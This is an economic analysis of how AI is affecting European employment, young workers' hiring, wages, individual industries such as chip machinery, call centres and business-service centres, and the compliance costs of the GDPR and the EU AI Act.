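A firm that needs fewer people usually cuts hiring before it dismisses anyone. If ten of a firm's 100 employees leave each year, it can shrink to 95 in a year by replacing only five of them. Its hiring halves, but employment falls by only 5% and nobody is dismissed. This is why Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, look for the first effects among young workers, who depend most on new openings.

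### Employment at firms that use AI

Aldasoro and colleagues found no fall in employment at EU firms that adopted AI, but this result has the same weaknesses as their productivity estimate, including its reliance on older data. Using the ECB's more recent survey of firms, Ferrando and colleagues found no sign that firms using AI were reducing their workforce. Firms said they used AI mainly to improve their processes, and less often to reduce personnel costs. Lane reports that AI use had a neutral effect on employment overall and a positive effect among intensive users, driven by firms that use AI for research and development. However, a firm that is expanding its research is likely to hire scientists and buy AI at the same time, so AI may not have created those jobs.

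Broader comparisons also show little change. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's AI adoption and its employment in either Europe or the United States. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms using AI reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years, as Inklaar (2026) notes in *Productiviteitswinst door AI op microniveau levert nog geen macrowonder op*.

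The most detailed European evidence comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which follows individual workers in Denmark. The researchers worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

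They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = change among users − change among non-users

If earnings rose by 8% after ChatGPT's release for both chatbot users and similar non-users, the estimated effect of chatbot use on earnings is zero. Because the method compares changes in earnings, lasting differences between the groups, such as users having always been better paid, do not affect the estimate.

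The estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workers who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, did no better or worse. Total hours changed by about the same amount at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at other workplaces, with any difference within 2%.

Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also took on entirely new ones, such as reviewing AI's output or writing rules for its use. About 17% of users reported new tasks where their employer promoted chatbots, compared with 8% elsewhere.

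Denmark is a good place to look for job losses from AI because AI use is high and firms can dismiss staff cheaply. But comparing chatbot users with non-users cannot detect a change that affects both equally, such as a fall in the market rate for legal drafting. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The bigger limitation is that the records end in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

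### Young workers

The main evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

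Firms reduced their number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

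Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in Europe, with mixed results. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) found it in Sweden (*Same Storm, Different Boats*), but Kauhanen and Rouvinen did not find it in Finland (*Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland*). Hernæs and Kostøl found no general decline in Norway, but they summarise a British study by Bouke Klein Teeselink that did find one.

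| Country | Workers | Employment in the most exposed jobs, compared with less exposed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Ages 22–25 | 5.5% lower by early 2025 |
| United Kingdom | All, with the effect concentrated in junior and high-wage jobs | 0.3% lower for each standard deviation of exposure |
| Denmark | Early career | Declines in several exposed occupations, not driven by workplaces that encourage chatbots |
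| Norway | Ages 21–30 | About 2% higher, but not statistically different from zero |
| Finland | Early career | No sign of displacement by AI |

Germany seems to resemble Norway and Finland. Its Institute for Employment Research found no significant decline among young employees, according to *Federal Government*, a heise online report on the government's reply to a question from the Green Party. In the Netherlands, however, Groenewegen and colleagues (2026) found signs of lower youth employment in occupations exposed to AI.

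Lodefalk and colleagues used official records of all Swedish employees to compare jobs within the same employer. If a shrinking bank loses young analysts and young receptionists alike, for example, the method ignores the shared loss and counts only the extra loss in the more exposed jobs. On this measure, employment also fell by 4.9% among people aged 26 to 30 and rose by 1.3% among those over 50. The American study reported a 13% decline on a similar measure with data to July 2025, so the Swedish effect was about two-fifths as large at roughly the same time.

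A weakness of the Swedish result is that employment in more and less exposed jobs was already moving differently before ChatGPT appeared, by about as much as the average effect of only 1% estimated for the whole period afterwards. In the result's favour, the earlier trend for young workers ran opposite to the later decline, which accelerated sharply in 2024 and 2025. The method does not explain the contrast with Finland, because Kauhanen and Rouvinen used the same kind of comparison. Their working paper, *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026), attributes a modest fall in early-career employment to demographic change.

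Hernæs and Kostøl had data on Norway's whole private sector up to February 2026. The number of software developers aged 21 to 30 grew until late 2022 and then fell rapidly, while the number aged 31 to 40 kept rising. Employment of young customer service agents also weakened, though less. But across the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, which also includes office clerks, sales representatives and policy administrators, young people did as well as in the least exposed fifth. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a small decline is possible.

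This may be changing. Hernæs and Kostøl ranked occupations by how much people use the chatbot Claude to automate the work, and found that young workers in the top fifth began to fall behind in the second half of 2025. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it matches the American finding on automation. A second Norwegian study, by Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono, used data going back to 2015 and also found effects too small to distinguish from chance. Iacono says in *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) that the data show a tendency that could make it harder for young people to enter exposed occupations.

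Humlum and Vestergaard provide the most direct test of whether AI is to blame, because they know which employers promoted it. Young people's share of employment in the exposed Danish occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If AI caused this, the share should have fallen most at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but it did not. The data rule out an extra decline of more than a third of a point at these workplaces, which were 43% of the total. At most, then, their use of AI explains

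0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

or less than a quarter of the decline. This is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots had replaced many young Danes by 2024. It does not exclude the possibility that employers who had not yet adopted AI stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people later.

*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion: early-career employment fell by similar amounts in large EU and US firms, measured by the same method with data to October 2025. However, the Nordic registers deserve more weight, because the paper's figures come largely from online CVs, which are less complete than official registers. The paper also measures an occupation's exposure partly by the tone of news coverage about AI and the occupation's tasks. Journalists write gloomy stories about jobs where hiring is already falling, so this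 measure could link exposure to job losses even if AI had no effect.

The findings are most consistent for particular occupations. Employment of young software developers and customer support staff has fallen in Denmark, Norway and the United States. It is still unclear whether youth employment is falling across AI-exposed occupations in general, and European estimates range from no effect to a drop of about 5%.

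### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

It is hard to separate ChatGPT's effect on jobs from other changes that were happening when it was released. Central banks were raising interest rates quickly, which makes firms more cautious about hiring, and the pandemic boom in demand for digital services was ending. Both would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026), in *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, examine the worsening prospects of young workers in the euro area in the context of this wider slowdown.

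Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, which helps separate the effects of higher rates from those of AI. Lodefalk and colleagues studied 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements. They found that advertising in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to other occupations after the rate rise, and by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, though the second drop could be due to chance. This suggests that higher interest rates caused most of the fall in advertised vacancies. But more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release when the researchers used the measure of exposure that is standard in American studies, which makes the timing less conclusive evidence about the cause.

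National totals are also consistent with a general slowdown. In Germany, job postings have fallen since 2023 at every level of AI exposure, according to the consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*. In the Netherlands, unemployment among people aged 20 to 25 rose from 5.7% in 2022 to 7.9% in early 2026, according to official figures in PwC's *Minder banen voor jongeren*. The rise coincides with the spread of generative AI, but youth unemployment also rises in ordinary slowdowns, and the Dutch figures do not separate jobs exposed to AI from others.

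Interest rates explain a broad fall in hiring better than they explain a gap that keeps widening between young people in exposed jobs and everyone else. The American gap was still growing in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. In Sweden, the gap widened most in 2024 and early 2025, even though the central bank began cutting rates in May 2024. The end of the hiring boom is not a complete explanation either, because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it. AI probably accounts for part of the decline in the countries that have seen one, but nobody has yet measured how much.

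### What large employers say

The ECB regularly phones very large non-financial companies to ask about their business. Lane reports that these companies expect more business but have weak employment plans, and that they recently named AI, which lets them streamline their work, as one of the main reasons. The ECB's written survey of firms, by contrast, found no negative effect.

This contradiction arises partly because the ECB's written survey and its calls reach different firms. The survey includes thousands of small firms, most of which use AI lightly, while a multinational with 5,000 people processing invoices has far more to gain from automating that work. The calls are also about plans, and planned cuts take time to show up in staff numbers. Executives may also be crediting new technology for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than blaming rising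 costs.

Several large employers in the Netherlands announced reorganisations in late 2025 in which AI played a role. *AI-gebruik blijft stijgen, begeleiding blijft achter*, a report by the Dutch employee insurance agency UWV, concludes that the employers wanted to save money because of high wage or energy costs, and hoped to use AI to soften the effects of the cuts. Cost pressure continued in 2026. UWV's *Arbeidsmarktprognose 2026-2028* warns that energy prices have risen sharply and would affect growth and purchasing power if they stayed high into 2027.

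AI can still have contributed to job losses in such cases. Suppose a bank needs to save €50 million because of energy and wage costs. It could cut 300 jobs without harming its service, or 500 if AI handles routine enquiries. If it cuts 500, AI is responsible for 200 of the lost jobs.

A company's announcement rarely contains enough information to make this calculation. The evidence that AI caused job cuts is strongest when sales are stable or growing, the company's AI already performs the tasks of the lost jobs, and the work has not moved to a cheaper country. If a company cuts jobs in every department after orders fall, its references to AI explain little. The ECB's contacts expect more business, so they meet the first condition, and their statements are a better warning of future job losses than the Dutch reorganisations.

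### Bargaining, works councils and short-time work

European labour institutions affect who loses out when a firm needs fewer workers. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Larger employers must negotiate with the council over mass redundancies, including compensation, and need its agreement before they introduce software that can monitor staff. These rules slow layoffs and the introduction of some AI tools. They also give firms a reason to rely on retirement, retraining and voluntary departures instead of layoffs, which protects existing employees but leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

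Short-time work is another alternative to layoffs, in which an employer temporarily cuts its employees' hours and the state replaces part of the pay they lose. It suits a parts supplier waiting for orders to recover much better than a call centre where AI has permanently taken over the calls. It can also mean that studies that count employees rather than hours, as the Swedish and Norwegian ones do, miss a fall in demand for labour.

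Strong job protection may reduce hiring while firms are unsure what AI will be able to do. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, and by more in countries with stricter employment protection (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). Firms probably hesitate to hire people who may be hard to dismiss if AI can soon do the job. However, job protection cannot be the main cause of the differences between countries, because there has been no general decline among young workers in Norway, where protection is strong, but a large one in the United States, where it is weak.

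Swedish law gives employees with longer service more protection when a firm makes redundancies. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap between younger and older workers, even if AI is equally good at the work of both.

*AI and the job market*, published by the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, argues that strong labour protection and dialogue between employers and unions help countries use AI to improve jobs rather than eliminate them. This is compatible with the evidence on job postings, because works councils and unions mainly represent people who already have jobs. They may improve those jobs while young people outside the firm wait longer to be hired.

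### Wages

Aldasoro and colleagues found that workers at firms using AI earned higher wages, but AI may not be the cause. In the Danish records, chatbot users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if not. The whole difference already existed before ChatGPT's release, because better-paid people were more likely to start using chatbots.

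Other European evidence also shows little change in pay. Hernæs and Kostøl found no divergence in Norwegian earnings between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no lasting differences in Finnish wages. In the ECB survey, firms that used AI expected about the same wage growth as firms that did not.

Collective bargaining may hold some wages steady, but it cannot be the only reason they have barely moved. Union agreements in the Nordic countries set minimum rates for whole sectors and make it hard to cut the pay of one occupation, so Hernæs and Kostøl expect Norwegian firms to adjust employment rather than wages. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on wages even among Danish software developers and marketing staff, who have more scope to negotiate their own pay. American wages have not diverged either, although few American workers have union agreements.

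Averages could also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Klein Teeselink and Carey find that the effect on wages depends on which part of a job AI automates. If AI does a personnel manager's paperwork, the manager is left with handling disputes, which fewer people can do, so pay rises. If it does the expert part, as in some junior programming jobs, more people can do the job and pay falls.

In Denmark, chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may have helped them qualify for better jobs, but people often change occupation because they have found better pay, so most of this gain could have happened without AI.

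### What workers expect

In 2025, the ECB asked euro area workers how technology, including AI, would affect their job or prospects over the next five years. Lane reports that 43% expected a positive effect, 34% expected none and 23% expected a negative one. Young people and graduates were more optimistic than average, although they do much of the work that AI can help with and the hiring evidence is most worrying for the young.

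In Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026), 41% of Dutch workers said AI could do part of their job and 4% said all of it. Almost half of these workers, or a little over a fifth of all workers, were concerned about the consequences. That share is close to the ECB's 23%, although the ECB asked a different question. People are more pessimistic about the economy as a whole than about themselves. About 75% of Dutch adults expected AI to eliminate jobs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Three-quarters of Dutch adults fear AI will cause job losses, survey finds* (2026).

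Lane cites a survey of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in which senior executives expected AI to reduce employment, while employees expected AI to increase it. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast is probably the better guide to the next few years, although they may overestimate how quickly their firms can reorganise.

These expectations can also affect the employment figures directly. Hernæs and Kostøl point out that people entering the labour market since 2022 may be avoiding occupations they think AI threatens. If fewer young Norwegians train as programmers, the number of young programmers will fall even if employers want as many as before. Researchers cannot tell from the registers whether such a fall reflects fewer people entering the occupation or lower demand from employers.

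## Which European industries gain and which are at risk

AI can affect an industry in three ways. The industry may sell equipment or services to the companies building AI, as makers of chip machinery do. It may use AI to cut its costs or improve its products, as a carmaker does when cameras inspect its welds. Or it may lose customers to AI, as a translation agency does when a client translates its manuals with a chatbot instead. Many industries face more than one of these effects. IT consultancies, for example, earn money by installing AI for clients who may later need fewer consultants.

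### Suppliers to the AI build-out

Europe sells few AI models or chips. The columnist Soumaya Keynes notes in The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026) that only one of the 64 leading language models is European. Europe's main contribution is equipment. Lane says the biggest companies supplying the AI boom are mostly American, Chinese, Taiwanese or South Korean, with the Dutch company ASML an exception. ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC need these machines to produce the processors in AI data centres. Demand is high. Colajanni cites a forecast that a few American technology companies will invest about $725 billion in 2026, several times the EU's annual budget.

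In September 2026, Dutch machinery output was 43% higher than a year earlier, which Keynes attributes to ASML's success. Output had also risen by 2% in the year to September 2025, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Manufacturing output over 2 percent higher in September year on year*, so this was not a rebound from a slump. A single month's figure may be unrepresentative, because ASML's most advanced machines cost hundreds of millions of euros each and a few extra deliveries can move the total. But the Dutch bank ABN AMRO sees the same cause behind a longer run of growth. Its *Dutch manufacturing sector sees strong increase in exports* reports that machinery accounts for much of the growth in Dutch industry, and its *AI propels Dutch manufacturing output growth* concludes that investment in AI data centres is probably the main driver.

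Dutch manufacturing is growing faster, but in fewer sectors. In September 2025, output was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, and nearly two-thirds of sectors were growing. By June 2026, the growth rate had risen to 4.6%, but fewer than half of the sectors were growing, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Manufacturing output in June almost 5 percent higher, year on year*. The Dutch chip sector is large, with turnover of €46 billion according to the official figures in IO+'s *Dutch chipmaking boom*. It includes the chipmaker NXP, ASM International, which makes machines that deposit thin layers of material on chips, and many small suppliers around Eindhoven.

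Equipment makers are also unusually exposed to a slowdown, because their sales depend on how fast chipmakers expand. For example, a chipmaker that has 100 machines and replaces a tenth of them each year must buy 30 to expand by 20%, 10 as replacements and 20 as additions. If it then stops expanding, it needs only 12 replacements the next year, so its orders fall by 60% even though it is making as many chips as before.

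Some smaller suppliers have already had to cut back while demand for chip machines was growing. The Dutch bank ING reports that growth at equipment makers was under pressure in 2025 because customers took longer than expected to run down their stocks. According to ABN AMRO's *Dutch manufacturing production growing reasonably fast*, some of ASML's suppliers made parts too early, expecting orders, and then had to cut production and jobs.

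Data centres also need transformers, switchgear, backup power and cooling, which European companies such as Schneider Electric and Siemens make. Keynes reports that EU exports of goods for powering, cooling and running data centres are growing quickly. These companies face more competition than ASML, but they can sell much of the same equipment to grid operators, factories and hospitals if the AI boom ends.

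### How much the build-out adds to growth

Goldman Sachs estimates that the AI infrastructure boom has added about 0.1 percentage points to European growth, according to Keynes. The figure is small because the industries involved are small:

contribution to growth = industry's share of GDP × its growth rate

An industry that makes up 0.5% of GDP and grows by 20% adds 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth. This contribution lasts only as long as the industry keeps growing. If data-centre orders settle at a high level, European suppliers will still earn more than before the boom, but they will no longer add to growth.

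Even so, 0.1 points matters when little else is growing. In his October 2026 speech *AI adoption in Europe*, Lane attributed much of the recent growth in the euro area's market output to computers, electronics and information and communication services. Keynes puts that growth in market output at only 0.6% since the start of 2025. The industries Lane named also sell many things unrelated to AI, so their growth is the most that the build-out could have contributed through them.

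European suppliers depend mainly on customers abroad. Digital investment was 3.3% of GDP in the euro area by mid-2026 and 7.3% in the United States, according to ECB estimates in EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026). Demand at home is also rising. Firms told the ECB that AI had increased their planned capital spending for 2026 by about 10%, but they spend much of that money on American software and computing, which adds to American output.

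### What AI does in a factory

Factories use AI mainly to inspect products, predict breakdowns and adjust production processes. Take a factory that makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective. A camera system learns from labelled photographs to recognise defects. If it catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good parts, it sends

98 + (0.02 × 9,900) = 296 parts

to a human inspector. That person checks 296 parts instead of 10,000, and only two defective parts get through. Such savings may be one reason why Colajanni found the strongest links with productivity for image recognition and process automation.

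The gains from a single AI project can be small. At its plant in Regensburg, Germany, BMW uses AI to monitor the conveyors that carry cars through assembly. The system checks data the conveyors already produce for warning signs such as unusual power consumption, so technicians can remove a faulty carrier before it stops the line. BMW reported in 2023 that this avoided about 500 minutes of stoppages a year. If the line makes one car a minute and runs 16 hours a day, 230 days a year, that is 500 extra cars, or about 0.2% of annual output. BMW would need about 18 projects of this size to match the 4% productivity gain that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for European firms using AI.

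BMW reported this figure itself, and newer systems may achieve more. Still, it shows why manufacturers can use AI successfully without a visible change in industry statistics, because a well-run factory has already removed most of the waste that is easy to find.

### Cars, machinery, chemicals and medicines

Carmakers and machinery companies can also put AI into what they sell. A harvester that recognises weeds, or a machine tool that corrects its own errors, can sell for more. European firms seem to put less weight on this kind of gain than American ones. Keynes, citing a new EIB survey, reports that American executives tend to see higher sales as AI's main benefit, while Europeans lean more towards lower costs and greater efficiency. Rivals can match cost savings more easily, and competition then pushes firms to pass them on to customers.

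AI can find the temperature and pressure at which a chemical plant wastes the least energy, but the savings are small compared with the European industry's energy cost disadvantage. If energy makes up 30% of a European plant's costs and an American rival pays half as much for it, the European plant's disadvantage is 15% of its costs. AI that cut the plant's energy use by 5% would save 1.5% of its costs, a tenth of the gap, and the rival could install the same software. Dutch chemical output had already fallen 3.6% over the year to September 2025.

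Pharmaceutical companies have more to gain because a patent lets them keep the income from a new drug for years. European drugmakers are also large exporters, so better medicines would improve Europe's terms of trade. The gains will come slowly because trials in patients still take years. A drug that AI helped to find in 2026 may not earn anything until the mid-2030s.

### Is Europe's industrial data an advantage?

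Many European policymakers hope that industrial data will make up for Europe's lack of large AI companies. American firms trained their chatbots largely on text from the internet, which does not include vibration readings from turbine bearings or the settings of a paint shop. European manufacturers have decades of such records and seem practised at using them, since they led American manufacturers in big data analytics and AI in the EIB's 2025 survey.

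A large amount of data is of little use if each firm holds only a small part of it. Suppose an AI system needs 1,000 examples of a defect that occurs in one part out of 10,000. Collecting them would take 10 million parts. A company that makes 500,000 parts a year would need 20 years, while 20 such companies could do it together in one. But these companies are often competitors, use different machines and label defects differently. They may also fear that sharing their data would reveal their production methods.

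Being able to combine data from many sources is a bigger advantage than owning data. The best-placed European firms are probably machine makers that can learn from data on thousands of machines at many customers, provided the customers agree to share it. A small parts supplier with ten years of unlabelled sensor readings may have nothing of value to an AI developer.

China also has industrial data, and probably more of it than Europe in several industries, given that its factories install many more robots. Europe more plausibly has an advantage over the United States, and in fields where European firms have special expertise, such as chip machinery. That advantage may shrink as models get better at learning from a few examples or from simulated ones.

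### Chinese competition and AI's part in it

China's industrial rise began long before AI could have contributed much to it. Draghi describes China competing more directly with euro area exporters, but that change came before generative AI was in wide use. The ECB expects the euro area to keep losing world market share because of persistent competitiveness problems, some of them structural (*Economic Bulletin, Issue 2 / 2026*, 2026).

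In cars, the effect of subsidies is easier to measure than that of AI. In October 2024 the European Commission imposed duties on electric cars made in China to offset state support, on top of the usual 10% tariff. The added duties on Chinese manufacturers ranged from 17.0% for BYD to 35.3% for the state-owned SAIC, reflecting the Commission's estimates of the subsidies as a share of the imported cars' value. Chinese carmakers also benefit from a very large home market and from battery suppliers that produce most of the world's electric-car batteries.

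AI changes the cost gap between Chinese and European carmakers only if one side gains more from it than the other, and the difference would have to be large to matter as much as the subsidies. If AI cut costs by 6% in Chinese car factories and 4% in European ones, China would gain about two percentage points, far less than the subsidies were worth to BYD by the Commission's estimate.

AI could matter more in the car itself. In February 2025, BYD announced that it would add driver-assistance software to nearly all its models in China, including some of the cheapest, at no extra charge. European carmakers have often sold such features as expensive options. If buyers start choosing cars for their software, European brands could lose customers even where their factories are equally efficient. This is the most plausible way AI could hurt Europe's car industry, but the effect of software is hard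 to separate from that of price, because the same Chinese cars are also cheap.

The pattern is similar in machinery and robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese manufacturers supplied 57% of the robots installed in China in 2024, the first year they outsold foreign suppliers there. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements, so the manufacturers' success is due more to price, scale and demand from Chinese factories than to AI. European ownership has also weakened, as the Chinese appliance company Midea has owned the German robot maker KUKA since 2017. AI that lets robots handle unfamiliar objects would greatly enlarge the market, and Chinese firms would start with the largest domestic customer base.

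### Software and IT services

AI can make software companies more productive and still take business from them. In an ECB simulation of the more favourable case, presented by Lane, total factor productivity in IT services rises by 30% in every country. By 2030, euro area output is 3.8% higher, real wages are 4.3% higher and employment in the IT sector is 4.4% lower, EconoTimes reports.

The small job loss depends on a large rise in demand. If IT companies produced no more than before, they would need about 23% fewer people (1/1.30 = 0.77). Ignoring changes in capital, a fall of only 4.4% means that their output rises by

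1.30 × 0.956 = 1.24

or 24%. Cheaper IT services could well bring in that much work, because many small firms cannot now afford custom software. But if demand grew by only 10%, employment would fall by about 15% (1.10/1.30 = 0.85).

Lane stresses that the results depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not predict AI's actual effects. The assumption that productivity rises equally in every country is especially favourable to Europe. If American companies improved faster, European ones could lose customers to them. The scenario also assumes that the productivity gains occur in IT companies. If a retailer instead uses an AI agent to build its own stock-control program, the software company that used to supply one loses the sale.

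So far, Europe's information and communication services industry as a whole is growing. Keynes cites a finding by the consultancy Capital Economics that the industry's productivity has grown unusually strongly, though AI's benefits are hard to see elsewhere. At the same time, employment of young programmers is weaker in some countries, and purchases of American software licences have been so large that they seem to have reduced the euro area's current account surplus, the amount by which its income from abroad exceeds its payments.

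### Translation, call centres and business-service centres

Translators were among the first to lose work to generative AI. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British association of writers and translators, 36% of translators said they had lost work to it. The true share could be lower, because the respondents were volunteers and people who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. Some of the income translators lose may stay in Europe and go to the German company DeepL, a major seller of AI translation. Human translators increasingly earn their living by checking machine output or translating texts where an error could do serious harm.

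Call centres face a similar threat, as customer service was the most common use of AI in the Eurobarometer survey of smaller companies. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Shares in the French call-centre operator Teleperformance fell sharply. Yet in 2025 Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. AI can evidently take over most routine enquiries, but the remaining ones are harder and still need staff.

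Business-service centres handle invoices, payroll, customer support and IT for multinational companies. Poland's employ more than 400,000 people, and Romania and Ireland also host many. Eastern European centres are attractive largely because their wages are lower, and AI reduces the value of that difference. Suppose 1,000 hours of invoice processing cost €40,000 in Germany and €15,000 in Poland. If AI does 800 of those hours for €5 each, the costs become

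Germany: (200 × €40) + (800 × €5) = €12,000

Poland: (200 × €15) + (800 × €5) = €7,000

The saving from moving the work to Poland falls from €25,000 to €5,000, which may be too little to justify managing a team in another country. A German company might then automate the work at home instead of opening a Polish centre.

Existing centres have some protection. They have the data and the staff who know the procedures, so a company may choose them to run its AI systems for the whole group. Many have already moved into more demanding work such as financial analysis and software development. Ireland is different because its wages are high and American technology companies use it as a base for selling to Europe, so its centres are more exposed to decisions made in California than to the loss of a wage advantage.

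The danger to these centres is still mainly a forecast. But Poland and Romania have more to lose than one would expect from their national AI adoption rates. Although few Romanian firms use AI, foreign clients can automate the work they buy from Romania.

### Banking and insurance

Banks and insurers work almost entirely with information, so they are natural heavy users of AI. They have long used statistical models to detect fraud and set prices, and newer AI can read loan documents, summarise insurance claims and answer customers. The savings could be large, but the EIB survey behind the 4% productivity estimate excludes finance. AI may also make customers more demanding. Suppose a bank holds €100 billion in accounts that pay no interest and earns 2% on the money. If AI assistants lead customers to move a tenth of it to better accounts elsewhere, the bank loses €200 million a year, while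 the customers gain and GDP may hardly change.

### Industries compared

The evidence is strongest for suppliers of equipment and weakest for the industries whose products AI could replace.

| Industry | How AI affects it | Main evidence | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Sells to the build-out | Dutch machinery output up 43% in a year | Strong gain, but vulnerable to a fall in chipmakers' investment |
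| Electrical equipment and cooling | Sells to the build-out | Fast-growing EU exports for data centres | Gain |
| Cars | Uses AI in factories and vehicles | BMW's 0.2% gain in running time; BYD's free driver assistance | Small savings, with a risk of losing buyers to Chinese brands |
| Other machinery and robots | Uses AI in factories and products | High use of data analytics; growing Chinese robot makers | Gain for specialists, risk for makers of standard machines |
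| Chemicals | Uses AI to save energy and materials | Little measured effect | Small gain, outweighed by energy costs |
| Pharmaceuticals | Uses AI in research | Mostly potential | Gain, probably not before the 2030s |
| Software and IT services | Sells, uses and competes with AI | Strong recent productivity growth; ECB simulation | Higher output, probably fewer jobs |
| Translation | AI replaces much of the product | Survey of British translators | Loss |
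| Call centres | AI replaces routine enquiries | Klarna's assistant and its later rehiring | Loss of routine work |
| Business-service centres | AI replaces routine work and weakens the wage advantage | Mostly reasoning from costs | At risk, especially in Poland and Romania |
| Banking and insurance | Uses AI heavily | Little evidence on productivity | Lower costs, but customers may get much of the gain |

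## Whether EU rules on data and AI slow European firms

Critics of EU regulation mostly have in mind the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Draghi blames regulation for part of the weakness of Europe's technology sector. Lane lists regulation among the structural obstacles to AI adoption, along with the large number of small firms, shallow capital markets and, in some countries, slow movement of workers between jobs. He thinks the rules can raise costs and uncertainty for firms that adopt AI early.

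### How a rule can cost output

These laws can reduce output in four ways, and the costs fall on different firms.

| Type of cost | Example | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | Testing and documenting software that ranks job applicants | Developers, with lighter duties for users |
| Uncertainty about what is allowed | A clinic shelves a project because its lawyers disagree about the rules | Both, especially small firms without lawyers |
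| Products withheld or delayed | A chatbot reaches Europe months after the United States | Users, and developers who build on the product |
| Data that cannot be used | A retailer deletes customer records it could have used for forecasting | Both |

Most European firms buy AI rather than build it, so costs to users matter most for productivity across the economy. Costs to developers matter more for whether Europe has its own AI companies, though developers pass some of these costs on to users through higher prices.

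### The AI Act's tiers

The duties for an AI system depend mainly on its purpose. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) divides systems into four tiers. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems come next, and they must meet a long list of requirements before firms may sell them. The third tier must follow transparency rules, such as the rule that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters and sales forecasts, are largely free of specific duties.

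A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because it is itself a regulated product, like some medical software. It can also be high-risk because it is used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. BMW's conveyor monitoring would probably not count as high-risk, because the EU has since made clear that AI used only to optimise performance is not a safety component.

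Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers must document these models and have a policy for respecting copyright, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect the models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

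### What a recruitment-software firm must do

A hypothetical firm with 50 employees and annual sales of €6 million sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). The firm is the "provider" and its customers are the "deployers".

Before selling the software, the firm must look for ways the software could do harm, such as marking down people with career breaks, and reduce those risks. It must check its training data for suitability and bias. It must write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking. It must also test the software's accuracy and security, and run a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing and complaints.

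The firm then checks its own product against these requirements, since recruitment software doesn't need an outside inspector. The firm signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark that also appears on toys and machinery, and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

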